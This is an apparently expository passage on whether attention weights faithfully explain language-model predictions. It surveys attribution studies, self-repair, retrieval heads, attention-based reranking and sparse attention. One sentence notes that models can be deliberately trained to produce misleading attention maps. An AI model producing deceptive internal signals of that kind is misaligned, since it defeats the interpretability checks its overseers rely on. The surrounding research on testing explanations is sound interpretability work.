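To test the other premise, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but replaced its attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The search moved the emphasis to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights of this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace found very different weights that gave nearly the same prediction for many texts in every collection. The clearest exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few telltale words determined the prediction.

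Such weights are easy to find because, in this formula, the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the evidence $e_t = \theta \cdot h_t$ at each word $t$. If three words have evidence of −4, −2 and 0, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give −2. The IMDb reviews averaged 179 tokens. For a review of that length, the 179 weights must sum to 1 and keep the prediction fixed. These two conditions leave 177 dimensions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative.

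In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but not this part of the argument. They replied that "existence does not entail exclusivity," meaning that attention weights may provide an explanation without being the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and had chosen new ones separately for each text. No one had shown that a trained model would ever produce such weights.

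Jain and Wallace had conceded that the network might be unlikely to compute the substituted weights. They had also conceded that a prediction might have several valid explanations, in which case they thought a model should highlight all of them. That standard requires completeness as well as faithfulness. In the program that reads from left to right, "clumsy" could have produced the verdict but "dull" did, so an explanation that names only "dull" is faithful. The substituted weights do show that we can't infer from the prediction alone which words the network emphasised, and that a high weight doesn't make a word necessary.

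### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors represent. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Amazon and Yelp. The main design used one attention layer to combine words into sentence vectors and another to combine the sentence vectors into a vector for the whole text.

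They set the highest sentence weight in the final layer to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. Then they did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen sentence. In 7.6 to 12.2 percent of texts, depending on the collection, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision and zeroing the random one did not. The reverse was rare, so the weights carry some information. But in 84.2 to 89.6 percent of texts, neither test changed the decision, although most texts had ten sentences or fewer.

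This mostly shows that the top sentence was unnecessary, since a question about sport may well mention sport in several sentences. Serrano and Smith partly addressed this objection in another experiment, where they removed items one after another until the decision changed, first in order of attention weight, starting with the highest, and then in order of gradient. If attention identified the most important items, other orders should rarely have changed the decision sooner. In every model that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, the gradient order changed the decision sooner at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

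They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which seems a fair summary. They also pointed out that counting changed decisions suits tasks with a few classes better than language modeling, where almost any removal can change the predicted next word.

### Four tests of a model's weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests to decide when attention weights are worth interpreting. They used the same kind of LSTM and tested it only on tasks with two classes.

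Wiegreffe and Pinter began by giving every word the same weight. They argued that attention weights don't explain a model's predictions if the model does just as well with equal weights. On two collections of news texts, equal weights lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both collections from the later tests, although Jain and Wallace had used them as evidence.

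Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting numbers. The attention weights remained fairly similar for single sentences from film reviews (SST). The weights varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace could find very different weights for these patients.

For the third test, they took the attention weights from the LSTM and froze them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights were arbitrary, they shouldn't help this network. For the final test, they trained a second model to make the same predictions as the first with different attention weights. This avoids the objection to Jain and Wallace's method, because a model computes the weights itself for every text.

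| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

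The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the LSTM's weights pick out useful words, but weaker evidence that the LSTM relied on those words, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different network.

The second models matched the LSTM's accuracy on all four collections with substantially different weights, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts. On every collection except anemia, these new weights were poor guides for the simple network. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as a sign that the new weights were worse explanations, but they also warned against expecting attention to give one true explanation of a prediction.

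Whether the second models count against attention depends on whether two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this as an assumption in the debate, without endorsing it. It is doubtful, because a version of the review program that reads from right to left would always reach the same verdict but would stop at "clumsy" instead of "dull". The two versions should have different explanations, and both explanations can be faithful.

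The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of training failed to produce different weights for question answering and for inference between sentences. Bastings and Filippova add that people can deliberately train a model to produce misleading attention maps.

### From one attention layer to thousands of heads

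The 2019 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are transformers. Serrano and Smith cautioned that models with several attention heads might behave differently. The argument about mixing is stronger for transformers because they have many attention layers.

The count of 177 free dimensions does not apply to a transformer, because a head's output doesn't feed a single yes-or-no prediction but is a vector that many later components can use. That vector is only one of thousands that the model adds to the residual stream, though, so it should be even less surprising when changing one head's attention weights leaves the prediction intact.

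Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, which checks whether a model needs its attention weights at all, is still useful. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that random weights hardly affect text classification, while equal weights substantially harm translation. Similarly, the transformers that Dong and colleagues trained in 2025 with fixed random attention classified reviews well but failed at lookup tasks. The 2019 dispute therefore relied heavily on tasks where attention mattered little.

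Transformers also make it harder to know which weights to examine. An LSTM with one attention layer produced one set of weights for each text, while a large transformer produces thousands of sets at every position, and a large weight doesn't show which heads to look at. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early studies that disabled heads found that those with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important. Heads that attended strongly to neighbouring tokens were among the least important.

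### Tracing the prediction back to the input

Bastings and Filippova thought the dispute had overlooked an easier solution. Most participants wanted to know which input words mattered to a prediction, and input attribution methods had already been designed to answer that question. These methods usually take into account the whole path from the input to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the computation.

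One simple method multiplies the gradient by the input vector:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f \cdot x_i$$

The multiplication distinguishes how sensitive the output is to an input from how much that input contributed to it. If $f = 3a + b$, with $a = 0$ and $b = 5$, the output is three times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$, but its entire value comes from $b$.

Redundant words are harder to handle. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if "dull" and "clumsy" are present and 0 if not, and let $f = \min(1, a+b)$ be the program's negative verdict. When both words are present, the gradient for each is zero, and removing either one leaves $f$ unchanged. A method called integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. In the first half of the path, $a+b$ is below 1 and each word's gradient is 1. In the second half, $a+b$ is above 1 and each gradient is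 0. Each word therefore gets a score of 0.5.

That division of credit is sensible, but it would be the same whether the program read left to right or right to left. Input attribution is a better guide than attention to how the output depends on the words, but it can't always show which words the computation used. Bastings and Filippova endorse no particular method and warn that a list of scores for single words explains a complicated model only in a narrow sense. They also think attention's role within a model is well worth studying for its own sake.

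### How researchers ask the question now

In 2025 and 2026, researchers more often ask what attention contributes to a computation, and they test their answers by intervening on the model. Kamath and colleagues argue that saying Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "Sally" because it attended to "Sally" is not a useful explanation, even if it is true, because the attention itself needs explaining.

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is descriptive and doesn't limit what a model can retrieve, partly because raising attention to function tokens brought no overall benefit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* likewise argues that attention patterns can be plausible without being faithful, and that inspecting them without intervening can't establish what caused an output.

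In some recent results, attention weights barely differ even when the model's behaviour does. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that was told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. Where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed, and "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide a few heads that behaved differently. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal that doesn't directly indicate which information a model uses.

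*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five texts inserted into a model's context. Only one affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the one that received the most attention. The comparison covered only 36 matched cases and one layer, so it is a counterexample to the fifth step, not an estimate of how often that step fails.

The definition of faithfulness has become more demanding too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that faithfulness comes in degrees, and requires that a test be able to refute an explanation. For example, if a method gives the same explanation after someone replaces a model's weights with random numbers, it can't be explaining anything about that model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls a set of importance scores faithful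 if it predicts the effects of specified interventions within a stated tolerance. The interventions must also keep the model in states that its training covered. Interventions on ordinary language models often fail this condition, and the rest of the model can then react in misleading ways.

### When later parts of the model compensate

Suppose a head attends to "road" and raises the logit of "wide" by 0.5. We disable the head, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call the missing 0.3 self-repair:

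$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

The direct effect of a component is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. Removing the component also changes the outputs of later components, and the total change in the logit includes the effect of those changes.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such reactions in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more as a result. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. These reactions were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the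 lost logits.

Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, and found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token better without the head.

Some of this compensation happens without any other component replacing the head's function. Before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to that of the other components shortens the vector, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. By Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate, this makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Another part comes from components that counteract the head. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting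 $0.7x$, removing the head also removes that subtraction, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The copy suppression heads that McDougall and colleagues studied respond in this way.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) concludes that apparent self-repair reflects opposition already present in the intact model. That fits the neuron in the example, but backup heads seem to do more. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), disabling ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from larger contributions by other heads and feed-forward networks, not from weaker copy suppression.

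Backup heads are easy to miss when heads are disabled one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which can copy a name when the three main heads for this task don't. It ranked all heads except the main three and scored how well the ranking put these eight near the top, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.60 when heads were ranked by the effect of disabling each one alone, and 0.94 when they were ranked by how much more each one mattered after the three main heads were disabled.

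A small effect after disabling a head therefore doesn't show that the words it attended to played no part in the prediction. Like "dull" in the program that reads from left to right, they may have contributed without being necessary. (Self-repair can't explain the 2019 results, because those networks had no later heads to compensate.) Researchers can reduce the problem by disabling several heads together or by holding the other heads' attention weights fixed, as Kamath and colleagues did when they tested the match with "Sally". Removal tests are still informative because, as Rushing and Nanda note, a few components matter far more than the rest, so incomplete repair seldom hides which ones are important.

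### When deletion makes the text unnatural

Deleting a word from the input can also make it look more important than it was. If we delete "road" from the sentence about the chicken, the model has to continue "The chicken didn't cross the because it was too". The probability of "wide" will likely fall, but this may be because the sentence is broken and not because the model relied on "road". Bastings and Filippova raised this objection in 2020, and it applies to tests of any importance score, including attention.

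Deletion is still a standard test. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) ranks attribution methods for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by how quickly the original answer becomes less likely as the highest-scoring sentences are removed. Removing whole sentences disrupts grammar less than removing words, but it can still leave a mathematics problem without a number needed to solve it. Like ungrammatical text, such a problem differs from most of the text a model learned from.

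A softer test randomly keeps or blanks out each token, using its importance score as the probability of keeping it. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favours methods with high average scores. Suppose one method scores four words 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 60 percent of them on average and the second 41 percent. If we test whether the kept words are sufficient for the original prediction, the first method has an advantage because the model sees more of the text.

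Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For $\pi = 0.6$, the second method in the example needs $\alpha = 0.5$, which gives it the same scores as the first method and therefore the same result. With this correction, Huang and Chan compared attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method, which combines gradients with a measure of how well queries and keys match, did well when the test removed important words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. A ranking from one kind of test may therefore not hold for the other.

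They also separate two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights for the altered text, so the result includes any shift of attention to other words. The other keeps the original text's weights, so the result mainly reflects the loss of the words' content. This second version comes closer to measuring what the model used when it processed the original text. Both versions replace some token vectors with zeros, which ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for. The deletion tests in which contribution weights did better than attention weights have a similar weakness, because they set projected values to zero.

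*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* would solve this by training a model on the altered inputs used in the test. For an existing model, a simpler precaution is to replace a word with another that fits. Luger and colleagues did this by replacing Ivory Coast with other African countries, which left the sentence intact and changed only the fact they wanted to test.

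## When attention weights do identify what a model used

Despite these difficulties, researchers have found attention heads whose weights indicate well which part of a text a large language model is using. Most of the evidence comes from tasks that require the model to look something up in its input. Dong and colleagues' transformers with fixed random attention failed at this kind of task.

### Heads that retrieve

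Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model a question about it. One hidden sentence was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. For each token of the model's answer, they checked whether a head gave its highest weight to that same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens for which this happened, averaged over about 600 tests with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens.

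In models from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's result on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. When some of the retrieval heads were disabled, a model's answer might include the sandwich but leave out the park. When all were disabled, the model made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

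The effect also appeared with real texts. Wu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about recent news articles, so that it could not answer from memory. Disabling retrieval heads lowered its F1 score by 9.2 percent in one test and 23.1 percent in another, while disabling random heads made no significant difference. When the model answered questions directly from memory, disabling either kind of head had little effect.

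The weights of these retrieval heads were informative even when the answer was wrong. When the model quoted an irrelevant part of the text, they attended to that part. When the model made something up, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

A high retrieval score doesn't prove that a head helps produce the answer, because a copy suppression head could also score highly. The disabling experiments show that the top heads help as a group, but some individual heads might not.

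Word-for-word copying is also a narrow criterion, since a model can use a passage without quoting it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measured how much weight the tokens of a question $q$ give to the passage $d^*$ that contains the answer:

$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in d^*} \alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

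Researchers ranked the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1-8B using only 70 questions about long chat histories. The top 32 heads, about 3 percent of the total, included only 8 of the top 32 ranked by copying. Disabling the top 32 heads from this new ranking made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though researchers had selected them with this type of test.

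In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the weights of different groups of heads to search for relevant passages, this time with random heads as a baseline. The last column of the table gives nDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality that reaches 100 when the most relevant documents are at the top:

| Heads of Llama 3.1-8B | Relevant chat passages found | Ranking quality on search collections |
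|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8% | 37.5 |
| All heads | 73.2% | 42.8 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5% | 43.4 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6% | 47.5 |

Sixteen well-chosen heads did better than all 1,024 together, so averaging over every head dilutes the useful weights. The choice of heads was also fairly stable across three separate samples of 128 questions. Each sample produced a list of 64 heads, and any two lists shared at least 50.

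A model can attend to the right passage and still use it badly. In a test that required checking claims about books, the selected heads of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters placed 94.6 percent of the relevant chapters in the top five, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model placed 98.2 percent. But when each model judged the claims from the chapters its heads had selected, the small model was right 24.4 percent of the time and the large one 74.1 percent. The small model's attention weights show where the evidence was, but not that the model would misjudge it.

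### Ranking documents by attention

A search engine can use the same information to put its results in a better order. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, gave a language model up to 100 documents followed by a search query. For each document token $j$, they added up the attention weights from the query's tokens across all heads and layers, and divided by the number of query tokens. Call the result $s_j(q)$. They then replaced the query with "N/A", which has nothing to do with any document, and subtracted the weights that remained:

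$$S(d) = \sum_{j \in d} \big[\, s_j(q) - s_j(\text{"N/A"}) \,\big]$$

(The scoring left out tokens whose difference was abnormally negative.) A document therefore ranks highly if the query increases the attention it gets. The subtraction, called calibration, removes attention that has nothing to do with the query. In Llama 3.1-8B, this included extra attention to documents at the beginning and end of the list, and to titles, names and punctuation.

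The main comparison was with RankGPT, a method in which the same model writes out a ranking. The scores are averages of nDCG@10 over eleven collections:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, which supplied the documents | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Ranking written by the model | 40.1 | 48.6 |
| Ranking from attention | 46.6 | 49.1 |

Most of the advantage of ranking by attention over asking Mistral to write a ranking probably comes from formatting, because Mistral wrote a usable ranking only 34 percent of the time. With Llama, the two methods were almost equal in quality, but ranking by attention took less than half as long.

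Without calibration, the score on two of the collections fell from 57.1 to 50.0. Using only the weights from the query's last token, instead of all its tokens, lowered the score to 46.3, and making both changes lowered it to 40.5.

One example shows that the method does more than match words. The query was the false claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*. In both the keyword search and the written ranking, the top result was a film that Kieślowski did direct. The attention method scored the passage about *Night of the Living Dead* higher, with high scores on the name of the real director, George A. Romero. That passage was eleventh in the keyword search and twenty-eighth in the written ranking.

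These results show that calibrated attention tracks what people judge relevant. They are weaker evidence about what the model uses, because Chen and colleagues did not have the model answer from the documents or test what happened when a document was missing.

Calibration can also remove too much. Karypis, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2026), in *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking*, confirmed that it usually makes rankings less dependent on the order of the documents, then added instructions next to the query, such as a long description of the user and what they need. If the instructions stay in the prompt when "N/A" replaces the query, they still direct attention to relevant documents, and the subtraction removes that attention. The results for Llama 3.1-8B, with 1 as the maximum, depend heavily on the kind of instruction:

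| What the researchers subtracted | Long description of each user | Short instruction, with exclusions in the query |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.677 | 0.836 |
| Attention with "N/A" and the instruction | 0.228 | 0.845 |
| Attention with "N/A" alone | 0.810 | 0.509 |

The short instruction is the same for every query and gives little information about which document is relevant, so its effect on attention is mostly a bias that should be removed. The long descriptions contain much of the information the ranking needs. Karypis and colleagues propose subtracting a mixture of the two baselines, in proportions chosen using a small set of examples. Even the best mixture did not always help. On a third task, whose queries contained negations, calibration lowered Llama's score from 0.700 to 0.655.

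### Learning which heads to trust

Relevance judgments can't reveal what a model relied on for a particular answer, but removing parts of the input can. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, used such removals to learn how much each head's weights should count. Their method, AT2, gives each source (a sentence or token of the input) the score

$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, \bar\alpha^{\,h}_s$$

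where $\bar\alpha^{\,h}_s$ is the attention weight that head $h$ gives the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the same for every text.

For example, suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain averages are 0.35 and 0.45, so the second sentence seems more important. If removing sentences shows that only the first head's weights predict changes in the response, its coefficient might be 1 and the other's 0. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.1, so the first sentence ranks higher. A coefficient can also be negative, to account for heads that suppress what they attend to.

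Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the coefficients using 2,000 texts with responses from the model. They made 32 altered versions of each text, removing each source with a probability of one half, and measured how likely the model was to give the original response to each version. They removed a source by blocking all attention to it in every layer, so no other position could pass its information on. Training started with equal coefficients, which amount to a plain average, and adjusted them until the total score of the remaining sources predicted the measured probabilities as well as possible.

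AT2 was tested on new texts with versions of Llama 3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. One test measured how much less likely a response became after the five highest-scoring sources were removed. Another measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects of random removals. AT2 consistently did better than plain averages and gradients on both tests. It did about as well as direct removal, which estimates the scores from many removals on the text in question, even for Phi-3.5-mini, whose plain averages were quite inaccurate. Coefficients learned from a general collection worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

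Once trained, AT2 is faster than direct removal, which needs at least 32 runs of the model for each new response to match it. AT2 takes less than half the time of one run. But training it takes about 64,000 runs, as many as direct removal would need for 2,000 responses at 32 runs each, so AT2 saves computation only for someone who wants to explain more than about 2,000 responses.

Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores also improved the models' answers to questions that required two passages from a longer list. The improvement was larger than from selecting passages by plain averages or by 32 direct removals.

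Fitted coefficients can't fix every problem with attention weights. If the model has stored the sentiment of "hates" at a comma and no head attends to "hates" itself when the model answers, "hates" gets a score of zero whatever the coefficients are. Scoring whole sentences reduces this problem, because the comma and the word usually belong to the same sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues add that AT2 ignores interactions between sources. The model also uses attention to predict probabilities for all possible next words, so if "cat" and "dog" are both likely, it may attend to evidence for both while writing only one.

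The same approach may work for images. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the weight each head gives a region of an image to predict how blocking attention to that region would affect the model's reasoning.

In a long answer, attention from the final sentence to the prompt can also miss a fact the model used, because the model may have written the fact down earlier in the answer and relied on that sentence instead. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* handles this by scoring the influence of every earlier sentence, including those the model wrote, and multiplying the scores along each path, much as attention rollout does with weights across layers.

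In a test with Llama 3 8B on questions that need several facts, this improved the results of both a score that combines attention with integrated gradients (from 0.470 to 0.418, where lower is better) and a score based on direct removal (from 0.341 to 0.307). Direct removal did clearly better than the attention-based score, which had no coefficients fitted to removals. But the test favours direct removal, because both replace sentences with the same end-of-text marker.

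### Training a model to attend to less

Another option is to change the model so that its attention weights are easier to interpret. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training two existing models while penalising them for every connection between positions. They gave each pair of positions a gate that is either open or closed:

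$$\alpha'_{ij} = g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}, \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

A closed gate can reduce an attention weight to exactly zero, which softmax cannot do. Training minimised the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss near a chosen limit.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections that remained | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |

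The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2 and 4 percent. OLMo's results on standard benchmarks changed little. The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a sparse Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 91.9 percent on the needle test, compared with 91.8 percent for an ordinary one.

In the sparse GPT-2, a head has far less than one open connection per position on average, so most heads do nothing most of the time. They hardly need an attention sink to stay inactive, and attention to the first token was close to zero from the sixth layer onward.

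The remaining connections are easier to link to a function. Draye and colleagues gave both versions of GPT-2 a string of letters to copy, and looked for the smallest set of heads that preserved 90 percent of the preference for the correct letter. They ranked the heads by the effect of replacing each one's output with its output on an altered prompt. The original needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Those 9 showed the clean pattern of induction heads. Across their other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections.

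They also used the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", whereas the original model needed more than 40 heads to carry the same share. The keys of those five heads depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", which fits what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

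These results explain the sparse model better than they explain the original. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50 percent. Their strongest connections overlapped by 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. Training had reorganised the computation, so an attention map from the sparse model isn't a simplified map of the original.

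### Finding what causes a high weight

A researcher who wants to leave the model unchanged can ask which part of an attention score caused the attention. Franco and Crovella introduced a method for this in 2025, called attention-causal communication. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, present an improved version, ACC++. It starts with one high attention weight and works as follows:

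1. It splits the residual-stream vectors at the two positions into the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward networks.
2. It splits the QK matrix into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition. The output of one earlier component along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight, then subtracts the largest ones in turn until the weight falls below a threshold.
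4. It repeats the procedure for any earlier heads that supplied these signals.

The 2025 version selected components and directions separately and used the scores to approximate the effect on attention. ACC++ recalculates the softmax weight, which matters because positions compete for attention. Suppose two positions have scores of 5 and 3, so the first gets a weight of 0.88. Subtracting a signal that adds 4 to both scores leaves that weight at 0.88, even though the signal contributes a lot to each score. Subtracting a signal that adds 1.5 to the first score alone lowers the weight to 0.62.

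For sentences like the one about John and Mary, the new version reduced the average circuit in GPT-2 small from 205 components and 639 links to 85 components and 154 links. In Google's Gemma-2 2B, it reduced the average from 688 components and 7,086 links to 87 and 215.

Franco and colleagues then had a language model describe each signal in words, and tested whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. It did for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The share was lowest in the largest model, so the method may work less well on much larger ones.

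ACC++ explains why a head attended to a word, but not whether that attention affected the answer. To connect the two, the researchers start from components that directly affect the answer's logit. On the sentences about John and Mary, they also removed some of the signals while the model was running, which often changed its performance.

### Checking an attention map

In the most convincing of these studies, researchers disabled heads to test them or fitted their weights to the effects of removals. Several also subtracted attention that didn't depend on the question, or trained the model to need fewer sinks. Retrieval heads also had to attend to the same word the model wrote, as we would expect if the OV matrix copies the attended word. No study did all of this, but the steps can be combined to check a single attention map.

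Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a suitable attention map from Phi-3.5-mini. The passage, about an American football game, mentions nine distances in yards, three of them for field goals by Neil Rackers. Asked for the shortest of these field goals, the model answers 21 yards, then adds a second sentence listing field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. For that sentence, one head in layer 19 attends strongly to "27", "21" and "25" in the passage, while two heads in other layers attend to words that seem unrelated. The map is real, but the outcomes of the checks below are hypothetical except where a result is given.

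We can first test whether the head matters by disabling it, holding the other heads' attention weights fixed to limit self-repair, and comparing the effect with that of disabling random heads. If the three numbers remain just as likely, the model didn't need this head for the sentence, however sensible its attention looks. If disabling one of the other two heads makes the numbers less likely than disabling this one does, we should examine that head's map instead.

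The next step is to check how the head affects the output when it attends to a number. If its OV matrix copies, attention to "21" makes "21" more likely. But the sentence is a list, and Yan and Jia found that models use attention to suppress answers they have already given. The printed map averages the weights over the whole sentence, so it doesn't show whether the head attends to "21" just before the model writes it or only afterwards, when the model has to avoid repeating it. A separate map for each token, together with the head's effect on the logit of "21", would distinguish the two. If the head lowers that logit, it makes "21" less likely, which is the opposite of the obvious reading of the map.

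The next step is to compare the weights with a baseline. The map is scaled to each head's highest weight, so a dark colour shows that a token got more attention than others, but not whether it got 0.5 or 0.005. A sink could have most of the rest. To see whether the attention depends on the question, we can give the model the same passage and answer after a question unrelated to field goals, then subtract the new weights from the original ones. If nothing is left, the head would have attended to these numbers anyway. If the new question were also about field goals, the subtraction could remove the attention we want to measure, as in Karypis and colleagues' experiments with long instructions. The passage already provides a partial control, because the head singles out three of the nine distances and so isn't simply attending to numbers.

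The final step is to intervene on the passage, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues did with 256 random removals. The resulting scores were high for tokens related to the model's statement and similar to AT2's scores, whereas the plain average of all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. This supports the choice of numbers, although it doesn't test the head in layer 19 by itself.

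A more specific test would be to change "21" to "23" in the passage but keep the model's first sentence, which already contains "21", the same. If the list still includes 21, the model may have copied the number from its own answer, which a map of the passage can't show. We could also replace "Rackers" with another kicker's name just before the 21- and 25-yard field goals. If the model then lists only the 27-yard one, it relied on the name too, even though the head in layer 19 attended mainly to the numbers.
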